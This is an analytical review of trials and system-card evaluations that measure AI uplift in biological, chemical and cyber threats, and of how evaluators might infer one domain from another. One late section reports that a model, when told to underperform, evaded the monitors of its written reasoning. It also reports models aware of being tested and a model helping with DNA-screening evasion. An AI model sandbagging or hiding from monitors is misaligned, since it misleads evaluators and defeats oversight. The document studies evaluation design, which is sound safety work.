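*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports the best-known early trial, run by the American research organisation RAND. Fifteen teams planned a biological attack, some with the internet alone and some with a language model as well. The plans were about equally viable, with no statistically significant difference (p = 0.64), and RAND concluded that the models of the time did not measurably change the risk. Walsh (2024) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the trial had too many limitations to be definitive and was more useful as a guide for later research. The trial used models from 2023, so its result is now mainly of historical interest.

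Other early trials produced mixed results, according to the review by Gupta and colleagues. In 2024, OpenAI found at most mild uplift from GPT-4 among 50 experts and 50 students. In 2025, Anthropic reported that people with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those without it, though each group had only eight to ten participants.

All of these trials scored written work. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) tested practical skill. Ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had no laboratory experience tried to make harmless bacteria produce a particular protein. On the first attempt, three of the five people with OpenAI's o1 succeeded, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. After a second attempt, four people in the o1 group and three in the internet-only group had succeeded.

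The final difference between the groups was one person, and specialists had helped participants who got stuck. Romero-Severson and colleagues present the trial as a pilot and conclude that if most people can complete a procedure without a model, a trial can't detect much uplift even if the model is very helpful. They recommend starting from an explicit description of the attacker and choosing a task that few people in the control group can finish.

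*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger laboratory trial. It randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Over eight weeks, participants used safe materials to attempt tasks that resemble the steps for producing a virus from a genetic sequence. The models ran without their usual safety classifiers, so refusals should have mattered less than in ordinary use.

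The main outcome was whether someone completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a laboratory virus. Of the 77 people with models, 4 did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6%). This difference is no reason to think the models did harm, because one or two people could have reversed it. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the research team's account, points out that the chance of completing all three tasks is the product of the chances of completing each one, which helps explain why so few people finished.

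The results on individual tasks were more favourable to the models. People with models succeeded at growing cells more often than people without them (68.8% versus 55.3%), although the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. They also did at least as well as the other group on 21 of 22 intermediate steps. When the tasks were combined in a statistical model, assistance was estimated to make success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). The data are therefore compatible with anything from a reduction of about a quarter to more than a doubling.

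The trial was too small for such a rare outcome. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Tacit knowledge was one obstacle, and both groups rated YouTube videos as more helpful than any single model. The models also often gave wrong advice about DNA sequences and materials, and novices struggled to spot the errors. SecureBio and RAND later analysed the participants' conversations and found frequent incorrect advice, according to a summary in Homeland Security News Wire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior researchers, told Hindustan Times, in *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, that the models quickly produced plausible but wrong answers.

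Novices did much better with models when the work stayed on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the hardest. Accuracy was about 5% without models and just over 17% with them, or about 3.4 times as high. The paper's headline figure, that people with models were 4.16 times as accurate, is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a correct answer rather than the share of correct answers.

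On SecureBio's virology questions, novices scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without, while experts averaged about 22%. Models working alone often did better than the novices who used them. On a set of molecular biology questions, the best model scored 49.2% by itself and the assisted novices scored 25.3%, so the novices missed much of the help available to them.

Uplift also varied within biology. On one DNA-design task, model assistance raised the average score from 16.7% to 77.8%. On a long virology task, people with models scored slightly lower than those without (53.4% versus 58.2%). Zhang and colleagues suspect this happened because they gave every participant the key scientific paper, so no one had to search for it. They also accidentally left out part of the task's instructions, and some models refused to help.

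### Comparing uplift across trials

If an evaluator compared one of these biology trials with Amazon's radiological result, the answer would depend on which biology trial they chose. Zhang and colleagues found large gains on questions, Hong and colleagues found a small and uncertain gain in the laboratory, and Amazon found no material uplift in biological attack plans. The first two results differed even though the trials used several of the same models.

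The choice of measure matters as well. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend an uplift ratio:

U = performance with the model / performance without it

They argue that the ratio allows comparisons between tasks and domains because it has no units. But it depends strongly on how well people do without the model, as the three trials show.

| Trial and task | Without a model | With a model | Gain in points | Uplift ratio |
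|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Hong and colleagues, three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1 | 0.8 |
| Hong and colleagues, growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% | 14 | 1.2 |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues, two attempts | 60% | 80% | 20 | 1.3 |
| Zhang and colleagues, all tasks | about 5% | about 17% | 12 | 3.4 |
| Zhang and colleagues, virology questions | 5.1% | 27.7% | 23 | 5.4 |
| Zhang and colleagues, pathogen questions | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31 | 4.0 |

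The gains in percentage points are similar for growing cells and for Zhang and colleagues' overall result, but the ratio is almost three times as high for Zhang and colleagues' result. The gain on the pathogen questions is larger than the gain on the virology questions in points, but smaller as a ratio. Amazon's rule uses differences, so its results could also look different as ratios. If nobody succeeds without a model, the ratio becomes infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio as a warning that the model has made something newly possible, but in a small trial a single lucky success would trigger that warning.

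Researchers also disagree about how much evidence should count as a finding. Amazon corrected for multiple tests to guard against false alarms. Vaccaro and colleagues consider false reassurance the more serious error and warn that strict corrections can hide real risks. They want researchers to report results with and without the correction, and to claim that uplift is absent only if a test can rule out effects large enough to matter. By that standard, failing to find material uplift in three domains does not necessarily mean there was none.

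Trials also differ in who takes part and what they already know. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) notes that uplift may depend on expertise, and that experts in neighbouring fields could use a model to fill gaps in their knowledge. Amazon excluded such experts because its policy concerns newly enabled novices. A model could therefore give little uplift to chemistry novices and a lot to trained biologists who want to learn chemistry.

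In a METR (2026) post, one of the researchers who ran the laboratory trial acknowledges that it directly tested only one threat, novices doing laboratory biology. He thinks the trial is still informative about many other threats because benchmark scores correlate across domains. But even within biology, the trial found a weak link between benchmarks and practical success. OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions, yet novices with access to it and other leading models rarely completed the core tasks.

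A better argument for applying the result to chemistry is that the obstacles are probably similar. Novices failed partly because they couldn't tell good advice from bad and couldn't get the best answers out of the models, and someone with no laboratory experience would probably have the same problems with a chemical synthesis. Similar obstacles wouldn't show that the uplift was the same size, though.

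Researchers could test this by running matching trials in several domains with several models. Each trial would need people of similar background, tasks of similar difficulty for those without a model, and a group that revises its work without one. Vaccaro and colleagues would add a condition in which the model works alone, which Amazon's trial lacked. They also propose using such data to forecast uplift from benchmark scores:

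U ≈ β₁ × BM₁ + β₂ × BM₂ + … + βₙ × BMₙ

Each *BM* is a model's score on one benchmark, and each β is the weight that best fits the results of earlier trials. Researchers could test cross-domain prediction by forecasting chemical uplift from biology benchmarks alone, then checking whether adding chemistry benchmarks improves the forecast.

Fitting those weights would take many comparable trials, which are slow to run. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, according to METR, and developers released four new frontier models while it was running.

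## Assessments of released models, domain by domain

Developers can't run a trial of that size for every release. They test most new models with question sets and agent tasks, decide which capability thresholds each model has crossed, and publish their conclusions in a system card, the safety document that accompanies a release. These conclusions cover the same model in more than one domain, so they are direct evidence on whether crossing a threshold in one domain implies crossing one in another.

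### What the thresholds require

OpenAI's upper levels are High and Critical. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels, and the table simplifies their 2025 wording.

| Developer and threshold | Domain | A model crosses it if it can |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Biology and chemistry | Give novices meaningful help in creating known threats |
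| OpenAI, High | Cyber | Remove a bottleneck to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets |
| OpenAI, Critical | Cyber | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems, or plan and carry out novel attacks on them, without human guidance |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Chemistry and biology | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain known weapons and use them |
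| Anthropic, CB-2 | Chemistry and biology | Replace the scarce specialists whom a well-resourced team would need to develop novel weapons |
| Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift level 1 | CBRN | Significantly help an attacker with few resources to cause mass casualties |
| Google DeepMind, cyber uplift level 1 | Cyber | Cut the cost of high-impact attacks to a tenth or less |

Anthropic has no matching pair of thresholds for cyber. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives verdicts on its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons and for automated AI research, but describes cyber capability by comparing the model with earlier ones. The card has no section on radiological or nuclear weapons.

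Some assessments already rely on general capability. Anthropic acknowledges that it is hard to say with full confidence whether a model passes CB-1. It treats Opus 5 as passing because the model is broadly more capable than earlier models that it had treated as passing out of caution. If a developer uses this reasoning to rate a model in several domains, the ratings will agree more often than the results of separate tests would.

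The wording of a threshold can also change between releases. According to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, from ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in company policies, CB-2 used to concern help for moderately resourced teams with expert support. It now requires that a model could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but a model that greatly helped an expert team without replacing anyone might have met the old description and would not meet the new one.

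### Biology before cyber at OpenAI

OpenAI first rated a system High in biology and chemistry in July 2025. The system was ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and run code. The rating was a precaution, as OpenAI did not have definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice. OpenAI first rated a model High in cyber in February 2026, when it gave that rating to the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published that July, rated all three models in the GPT-5.6 family High in both categories.

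The domain ratings diverged again within two months. In August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in GPT-6 Astra, which it had not yet released. It confirmed the Critical rating in September and left biology and chemistry at High.

OpenAI's leading models had different ratings in the two categories for about seven months, the same rating for the next seven, and different ratings again from September 2026. Assuming that the cyber rating matched the other would have overstated cyber capability in the first period and understated it in the last.

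The ratings are also so coarse that a model could improve a great deal in biology without its rating changing. The High rating in biology covers both ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI rated High without definitive evidence, and GPT-6 Astra, which scored two and a half times as high as expert virologists on SecureBio's questions. All three models in the GPT-5.6 family received the same pair of ratings, though one is the flagship, one is cheaper, and one is faster and cheaper still.

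Biology may have been rated High first partly because evaluators can't test it as directly. They can let a model attack an isolated network and see whether it gets in, but they can't ask novices to build a biological weapon with its help. A cautious developer will therefore raise the biology rating once it can no longer rule out the danger, but can wait to raise the cyber rating until the model succeeds at something close to the real task. The seven-month gap between the two High ratings partly reflects this difference in evidence, as well as any difference in capability.

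Models don't always reach capability thresholds in biology first. Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds somewhat below its critical capability levels, as an early warning. In 2025, it found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for cyber uplift but not the critical level in either cyber or CBRN. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version that reasons for longer, reached the CBRN alert threshold later that year. These were only alerts, but they came in the opposite order to OpenAI's High ratings, which models reached in biology before cyber.

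### GPT-6.2 Astra's uneven progress

OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, made uneven gains across threat domains. In OpenAI's tests of browser exploitation (turning flaws in a web browser into working attacks), the success rate rose from 31.5% to 53.5%. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes mixed results in biology, without a distinct step change.

SecureBio tested several configurations of the same model before its November 2026 release, including versions with OpenAI's biological filters switched off and a "railfree" version with no biological safeguards. The version with filters off scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, roughly 3 points higher than GPT-6 Astra, and about the same on a revised edition that is harder to answer through shortcuts. It improved modestly on the pathogen questions but did worse on molecular biology and on World-Class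 Biology.

These scores exclude refused questions, so they measure how well the model did when it answered. This matters because the method can change a score nearly as much as a new model can. For example, SecureBio's figure implies that GPT-6 Astra scored about 58% on virology, while OpenAI reported 55.78%.

Could a single rise in general capability have produced both the large gain in cyber and the small one in virology? Under the logistic formula that Epoch uses for its capability indices, a score *s* satisfies

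ln(s / (1 − s)) = slope × (capability − difficulty)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Going from 31.5% to 53.5% raises the left side by 0.92, while going from 58% to 61% raises it by only 0.12. The same gain in capability could explain both only if the browser test had a slope more than seven times as steep as the virology test. No positive slope would explain the lower scores on the other two biology tests, though chance might.

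The results differed just as much within biology. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of the outside test by Sequitur Research, which found large improvements. In a simulated laboratory, the model had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms and design experiments to check its own results, which would take weeks in a real laboratory. Once a run had started, the model designed the experiments, operated instruments, handled samples and recovered from mistakes without further guidance. OpenAI has not set a level at which the result would be concerning.

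In another exercise, two experts in pandemic science used the railfree version to look for ideas for new biological threats. They kept their prompts short and open-ended, as an adversary without specialist knowledge or a plan might. Turner reports that they concluded the model struggled to combine known biological concepts into creative or novel threats.

The model made its large gains in browser exploitation and in Sequitur's test on long tasks that it carried out with tools. It changed less on knowledge questions and was weak at inventing threats. The type of task may therefore predict gains better than the domain does. One exception is an agent task that tests whether a model can evade DNA order screening, where the railfree version scored 69.8%, slightly below GPT-6 Astra's 72.8%.

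GPT-6 Astra could already develop new ways to exploit software, according to OpenAI, yet its successor was weak at devising new biological threats. Feedback is faster in cyber than in biology, which may make it easier for models to find new methods and for developers to train them to do so.

SecureBio's work on screening evasion also shows how quickly willingness can change while capability stays about the same. Earlier OpenAI models refused every request on this task, even with the filters off. The first version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1%. In some cases it replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and kept helping, which could still teach a user a method that works on harmful sequences. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request.

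### Claude Opus 5 and the choice not to train on cyber

Anthropic came closer to an experiment with Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026. It says it did not deliberately train the model on cybersecurity tasks, and it attributes any cyber skill to general improvement. This is a weaker restriction than removing cyber material from the training data, as the filtering experiments did with biology. The training data presumably still included plenty about computer security in ordinary text and code.

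The table compares Opus 5 with its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and with Claude Mythos 5, a stronger model. The last column shows how much of the gap between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 the new model closed.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Share of gap closed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 47% | 59% | 56% | 133% |
| Open-source software: any success | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% | 99% |
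| Open-source software: complete exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 | 31% |
| Firefox: any success | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% | 87% |
| Firefox: complete exploits | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% | 55% |
| Chrome's JavaScript engine: complete exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 | 75% |
| Multi-stage attack scenarios | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% | 41% |

In the open-source test, the model starts from one of about 830 entry points into real software and must find and exploit a flaw. In the Firefox test, it receives known crashes and tries to turn them into working attacks, with some of the browser's defences removed. The last row covers nine simulated operations in which the model must coordinate many dependent steps. Anthropic disabled its cyber safeguards for these tests.

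Opus 5 was effectively level with Mythos 5 in virology. Its 3-point lead is about the size of the sampling error on a few hundred questions, and Anthropic reports the best score among several versions of the model. In cyber, Opus 5 was nearly as good at finding flaws but clearly worse at exploiting them. An evaluator who compared the two models only on virology would have missed that difference.

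The same evaluator would have predicted gains more accurately. Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 by 12 points in virology and on every cyber test in the table. Its rate of complete Firefox exploits rose almost sixfold without deliberate cyber training. This is some of the best evidence that general progress raises dangerous capability in a domain the developer has not targeted, though much of the progress was in coding, which is closely related to hacking.

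It is less clear why Opus 5 stayed behind Mythos 5 in exploitation. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi attributes part of the gap to the lack of cyber training, but he suspects that model size is also key, because the most complex tasks seem to benefit more from a larger model than everyday tasks do. He suggests that virology tests consist of separate steps that don't need a larger model. If he is right, the virology and cyber results differ partly because the virology tasks are shorter.

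Anthropic's biology tests support this. In one experiment, each model had 24 hours and a budget of $10,000 to plan and run a protein-design project and deliver 30 designs. The proteins had to attach to one muscle-regulating protein but not to a nearly identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs, ranked and checked. An early version of Opus 5 tried twice, at different effort settings, and got stuck checking its own work both times. It delivered 17 unranked designs in one attempt, after giving up on telling the two proteins apart, and none in the other.

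Three runs are too few to measure a difference reliably, but the pattern resembles the cyber results. In both domains, Opus 5 matched Mythos 5 on self-contained problems but fell behind on projects it had to complete from start to finish. Comparing short biology tests with long cyber tests would hide this similarity.

### Different evaluators, different pictures of cyber

The UK's AISI tested an early version of Opus 5 on three simulated networks and, unlike Anthropic, judged it about as capable as Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview, an earlier Mythos model. Anthropic reproduces AISI's findings in the card.

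On a simulated company network, Opus 5 completed the whole attack in 8 of 10 attempts. No model has fully solved the second simulation, a network with basic security measures. Opus 5 reached step 22 of 23, one step further than any other model, but completed fewer steps on average than the two Mythos models. Mythos Preview solved the third simulation, an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. Neither the later Mythos 5 nor Opus 5 solved it, though Opus 5 completed more steps on average than Mythos 5.

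The two sets of results are compatible. AISI builds its networks with common weaknesses such as outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords, so an attacker can advance by recognising and combining known problems. Anthropic's exploit tests demand more original technical work. Opus 5 was weaker at developing exploits, which would matter less on AISI's networks. AISI notes that nobody defends the networks during an attack, and it draws no strong conclusion about the industrial system.

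Whether capability in biology predicts capability in cyber therefore depends on the cyber test. Opus 5 and Mythos 5 were about level in virology and on AISI's networks, but on the Firefox test one produced complete exploits far more often than the other.

AISI's longer-term results are similarly hard to compare across domains. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models can complete, measured by how long they take a human expert, was doubling about every eight months. Its biology and chemistry results are scores on questions, which can't be converted into task lengths, so the two measures can't show which domain is advancing faster. The eight-month estimate also predates Opus 5 and Mythos 5.

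### When two models look the same in biology

Claude Sonnet 5, a smaller Anthropic model, is a real counterpart to models B and C in the invented example at the start. It scored 45% on the virology test, only 2 points below Opus 4.8, but it succeeded in just 3.3% of attempts at the multi-stage attack scenarios, compared with 24.4% for Opus 4.8.

Across the four Anthropic models with scores on both tests, the rank correlation between virology and attack scenarios is 0.8. Only Opus 5 and Mythos 5 rank differently on the two tests. This is weak evidence, because random rankings of four models would agree at least this well one time in six. The models also come from one developer, which probably trained them in similar ways.

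Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 shows that a gap between domains can be short-lived. Anthropic had reported that Mythos 5.1, released before Opus 5.5, substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all the cyber tests. Opus 5.5, released two months after Opus 5, matched or exceeded Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test in the card and differed only modestly from it in chemistry and biology.

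Opus 5.5 was at least level with the strongest Mythos model in cyber and close to it in biology, whereas Opus 5 had trailed in cyber. Assuming from Opus 5's results that Anthropic's Opus models are weaker in cyber than their biology scores suggest would have led to a wrong prediction for the next release. The results alone can't show whether the change came from targeted training or general progress, and the answer matters for future predictions.

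### A chemical verdict based on biology

In its system card for Opus 5, Anthropic in effect used biological capability to predict chemical capability. Anthropic gives one verdict for chemical and biological weapons together, and for Opus 5 it based that verdict on biology. All five automated tests in this category were biological, and Anthropic did no dedicated red-teaming for chemical weapons. Instead, it monitors for chemical risks and blocks content related to the most serious chemical weapons.

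These safeguards reduce the harm an underestimate could do, but they don't measure the model's knowledge. The card's general results include a test of ordinary organic chemistry. Task analysis supported inferring only some chemical skills from biology results.

Even within biology, the scores alone don't determine the verdict. Three of the five tests concern known weapons. On two long virology tasks, which Anthropic counts as one test, Opus 5 scored 0.802 and 0.872, both above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. Its virology score was far above the expert average. On the screening-evasion test, it succeeded against at least one screening method for 7 of 10 pathogens, short of the 10 that would have raised even low concern.

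The other two tests are early indicators for CB-2. In one, the model had to use measurements of unfamiliar RNA sequences to predict the properties of others and design better ones. The model's average score beat the 75th percentile of 57 specialists. In the other, it had to predict which modified versions of a harmless virus would assemble correctly. Using only its own knowledge, it did better than a specialised protein model.

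Opus 5 exceeded the notable level on both CB-2 tests and overall scored about as well as Mythos 5 or slightly better. Anthropic still concluded that Opus 5 did not cross CB-2 and was less capable than Mythos 5 in this respect, citing Opus 5's failures on longer projects such as the protein designs. The company regards the two tests as necessary but insufficient evidence. It also skipped expert red-teaming and uplift trials because it judged that Opus 5 did not go beyond Mythos 5.

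The verdict on Opus 5 therefore depends partly on the earlier verdict on Mythos 5. Anthropic had described that earlier verdict as much less clear than its judgements of previous models. Inferring chemical capability from the biology verdict would add another uncertain step.

Anthropic also gives Opus 5.5 a single verdict for chemical and biological weapons. It treats the model as having crossed CB-1 but not CB-2, because the model had not improved on several weaknesses that had counted against Mythos 5.1. In its summary of the assessment, Anthropic gives no separate result for chemistry and no verdict on radiological or nuclear weapons.

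Anthropic once used broader labels. Its *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 has a section on CBRN evaluations but mainly analyses biological threats, with tests ranging from virology questions to planning a biological attack. On this evidence, Anthropic could not rule out that the model needed ASL-3 protections, the third level in its safety policy, and released it with them. The heading alone could suggest that Anthropic had tested all four kinds of weapon equally.

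### The crossings in order

The table sets the main verdicts side by side. For Anthropic, the cyber column gives a comparison with other models.

| Date | Model | Chemistry and biology | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | ASL-3 protections, as a precaution | No threshold verdict |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | High, for the first time | Below High |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | High | High, for the first time |
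| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | High | High |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | CB-1, not CB-2 | Above Opus 4.8, below Mythos 5 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | High | Critical, for the first time |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | CB-1, not CB-2 | Level with Mythos 5.1 or above |

A single general ability that rose steadily and determined capability in both domains could produce OpenAI's dates, so the dates aren't enough to conclude that cyber capability overtook biology during 2026. For example, this ability might have been 0 in July 2025 and gained one point a month since. If the thresholds were 0 for High in biology, 7 for High in cyber, 14 for Critical in cyber and 20 for Critical in biology, a series of models improving at that rate would receive exactly OpenAI's ratings in the same months.

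In that case, a model's biology capability would perfectly predict its cyber capability for anyone who knew where the thresholds lay, even though the ratings repeatedly differed. The dates would look the same if cyber capability had jumped twice while biology capability stayed flat. Evaluators need the underlying scores to tell these possibilities apart, and the scores for GPT-6.2 Astra and Opus 5 suggest that neither extreme is right. Capabilities in different domains often improved together, but the sizes of the gains differed too much for one ability to explain them all.

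Scores are hard to compare over time, partly because developers change their tests. For Opus 5, Anthropic replaced one saturated cyber benchmark with two harder ones but left its three tests for known biological weapons essentially unchanged. A future model therefore has more room to show progress on the new cyber tests, while the biology tests may not register a comparable gain. OpenAI warns that its figures for earlier models may come from later versions of those models and may differ from the figures it published at launch.

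Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. During its alignment assessment of Opus 5, Anthropic saw elevated awareness of being evaluated, though less than in some other recent models. Its automated monitoring found no sign that the model underperformed on purpose. OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra make this less reassuring, because when researchers told that model to underperform, it could do so without being caught by the systems that monitor its written reasoning.

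A multiple-choice question about a dangerous virus looks much more like a test than an ordinary piece of software with a flaw in it does. If a model held back only when it recognised a test, its biology scores could therefore fall further below its true capability than its cyber scores, and the gap would look like a difference in skill. Nobody has shown that holding back affects one domain more than another.

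## What this means for the design of evaluations

Anthropic's policy sets the same thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, so the company could base a single verdict for both on biology tests. Other developers group the threats differently. A developer that sets one threshold for several threats can treat a test of one as evidence about the others, so the choice of groups already involves an assumption about whether capability in one domain predicts capability in another.

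### How current policies group the threats

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets High and Critical capability thresholds for biology and chemistry as one category and for cyber as another. It makes nuclear and radiological weapons a "research category", which means OpenAI studies the risk but sets no threshold. The first version of the framework tracked chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks as a single category.

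Anthropic has also narrowed the group of threats it treats together. Anthropic (2024) tied stricter safeguards to CBRN weapons as a whole. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, but not for radiological or nuclear weapons or cyberattacks.

| Policy | Chemical and biological | Radiological and nuclear | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | One category, with biology tests as the indicator | Research only | Separate category |
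| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | One set of tiers, with biology tests first | Under the CBRN heading, but in none of the tiers | Separate tiers |
| Anthropic | One pair of thresholds | No threshold | No threshold |
| Microsoft | One scale for all four CBRN classes | Same scale | Separate scale |
| Google DeepMind (2025 wording) | One threshold for all four CBRN classes | Same threshold | Separate threshold |

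OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework*, the second document in the table, to meet California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's Code of Practice. The framework's heading covers all four CBRN classes, but its middle tier concerns only "known biological or chemical threats". The top tier requires either a new threat as dangerous as the worst pathogens or a model that can carry out the whole production of a biological threat by itself. A model that is exceptional at chemistry but ordinary at biology would have difficulty reaching that tier.

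OpenAI tests biology first because its potential harm is greater. This reason is stronger under the Preparedness Framework, which defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The other framework also covers single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A chemical attack is much more likely to kill 50 people than thousands, so chemistry tests matter more under the lower threshold.

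These groupings could change. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was revising its Preparedness Framework after GPT-6 Astra came close to the Critical level in cyber.

Most policies are also too vague for outsiders to tell which tests a developer has promised to run. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve companies' policies, and all twelve got less than 25% for defining how much risk they would accept. California can fine a company up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but it is unclear what counts as a violation, for example whether a company that promises to assess CBRN risk can test only biology.

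### Deciding when to test, and replacing a test

Evaluators can use a result from one domain to decide whether to run a test in another, or they can use it instead of that test. Microsoft uses general benchmark results to decide whether to run further tests. OpenAI uses biology results to rate chemistry capability instead of testing it separately.

Under its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), Microsoft first tests its most advanced models on six general abilities: general reasoning, scientific and mathematical reasoning, reasoning over long texts, spatial understanding, planning and tool use, and software engineering. It calls the results leading indicators. It runs these tests during pretraining, after pretraining, after later training and before release, and repeats them at least every six months. If a model performs at the frontier, Microsoft then assesses its dangerous capabilities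 with adversarial tests, using fine-tuning and tools to try to bring out the model's full ability.

Microsoft chooses benchmarks on which the best models typically score below 70%. This avoids the saturation that makes WMDP's biology questions uninformative for Amazon's models. Microsoft considers general benchmarks the most useful early indicator for now, but plans to move towards testing dangerous capabilities directly at the early stage too.

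A general benchmark would probably miss a model with special training in one hazardous subject. When Microsoft fine-tunes an existing model, it runs the indicator tests only if the fine-tuning used more than a third as much compute as the original training. Retraining can restore hazardous knowledge with far less compute, as the unlearning experiments showed. The six-monthly tests might not detect the change either, because a model can learn a lot of virology without getting better at mathematics or software.

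If a developer uses the first result only to trigger further testing, and not to replace it, fewer harmless models will receive safeguards they don't need. When a harmless model triggers a second test, that test can clear it, and the developer loses only time and money. But under either approach, a dangerous model that scores below the trigger gets no further testing and no safeguards.

### How many dangerous models a screen would miss

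Suppose that scores in two domains are normally distributed and correlate at 0.73, Epoch's median for general benchmarks. Suppose also that a model is dangerous in the second domain if it scores more than one standard deviation above average there. Evaluators test the second domain only if the model's score in the first is above a trigger *c*, measured in standard deviations from the average.

For a model that scores *y* in the second domain, the chance of passing the trigger in the first is

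P(first score > c) = Φ((r × y − c) / √(1 − r²))

where *r* is the correlation and Φ gives the share of a normal distribution that lies below a value. With *r* = 0.73, *y* = 1.5 and *c* = 1, the value in brackets is (1.095 − 1) / 0.683 = 0.14, and the chance is 56%. Averaging over all dangerous models, weighted by how common each score is, gives 55%. A trigger as high as the danger threshold therefore misses about 45% of the models that are dangerous in the second domain.

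The table shows what happens to 1,000 models, of which 159 are dangerous in the second domain. A needless test is one given to a model that is harmless there. Some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding.

| Trigger in the first domain | Models tested in the second | Dangerous models found | Dangerous models missed | Needless tests |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 above average | 159 | 88 | 71 (45%) | 71 |
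| 0.5 above average | 309 | 125 | 33 (21%) | 183 |
| Average | 500 | 148 | 11 (7%) | 352 |
| 0.5 below average | 691 | 156 | 2 (1%) | 535 |

Lowering the trigger from one standard deviation above average to the average finds 60 additional dangerous models but adds 281 needless tests. Lowering it by another half a standard deviation finds only about 8 more and adds another 183 needless tests. Even the lowest trigger would spare evaluators 309 of the 1,000 tests.

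Even when the correlation is high, a trigger set too high misses many dangerous models. At a correlation of 0.90, a trigger one standard deviation above average misses 27% of them, while a trigger at the average misses less than 1%. At 0.48, the correlation Kearns found after adjusting for model size, the same triggers miss 62% and 21%. Evaluators who don't know the correlation should therefore set the trigger well below the danger threshold.

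A screen would save little work for the most capable models. A new flagship will almost always score far above the average of existing models, so any sensible trigger would send it for further testing. Screens are more useful for the many small, fast models that a company like Microsoft also builds, and for open-weight variants that nobody has time to test fully.

To learn how often a screen fails, evaluators would have to test some of the models it clears. With the trigger at the average, about 2% of the cleared models are dangerous. If evaluators tested 50 of them and found none dangerous, the true share could still be as high as about 6%. One developer is unlikely to release enough models for a more precise estimate, so developers would need to pool their results.

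### Failing an easy test

OpenAI notes that failing some evaluations can help rule out a capability, but passing them doesn't establish that a model has it. For example, a model that can't find an error in an ordinary laboratory procedure is unlikely to be able to guide a novice through a harder one, but it might find the error and still be unable to give that guidance.

This argument holds only if the test measures something that the dangerous task requires and the user couldn't provide, and if the model tried on the test. OpenAI says that if a model may be underperforming on purpose, evaluators should overcome the underperformance or use a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability.

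A skill that is necessary for causing harm in one domain may not be necessary in another. Some skills, such as following a long procedure, are necessary in almost every domain, so a model that lacks them is probably safe in several. But knowledge of viruses isn't necessary for making a chemical weapon, and a model could fail a virology test while knowing a lot of chemistry.

In the hypothetical example below, evaluators initially estimate a 20% chance that a model is dangerous in chemistry. They then give it an easy test in either chemistry or biology.

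| Test | Dangerous models that pass | Harmless models that pass | Chance of danger after a fail | Chance of danger after a pass |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Chemistry | 99% | 60% | 0.6% | 29% |
| Biology | 85% | 55% | 7.7% | 28% |

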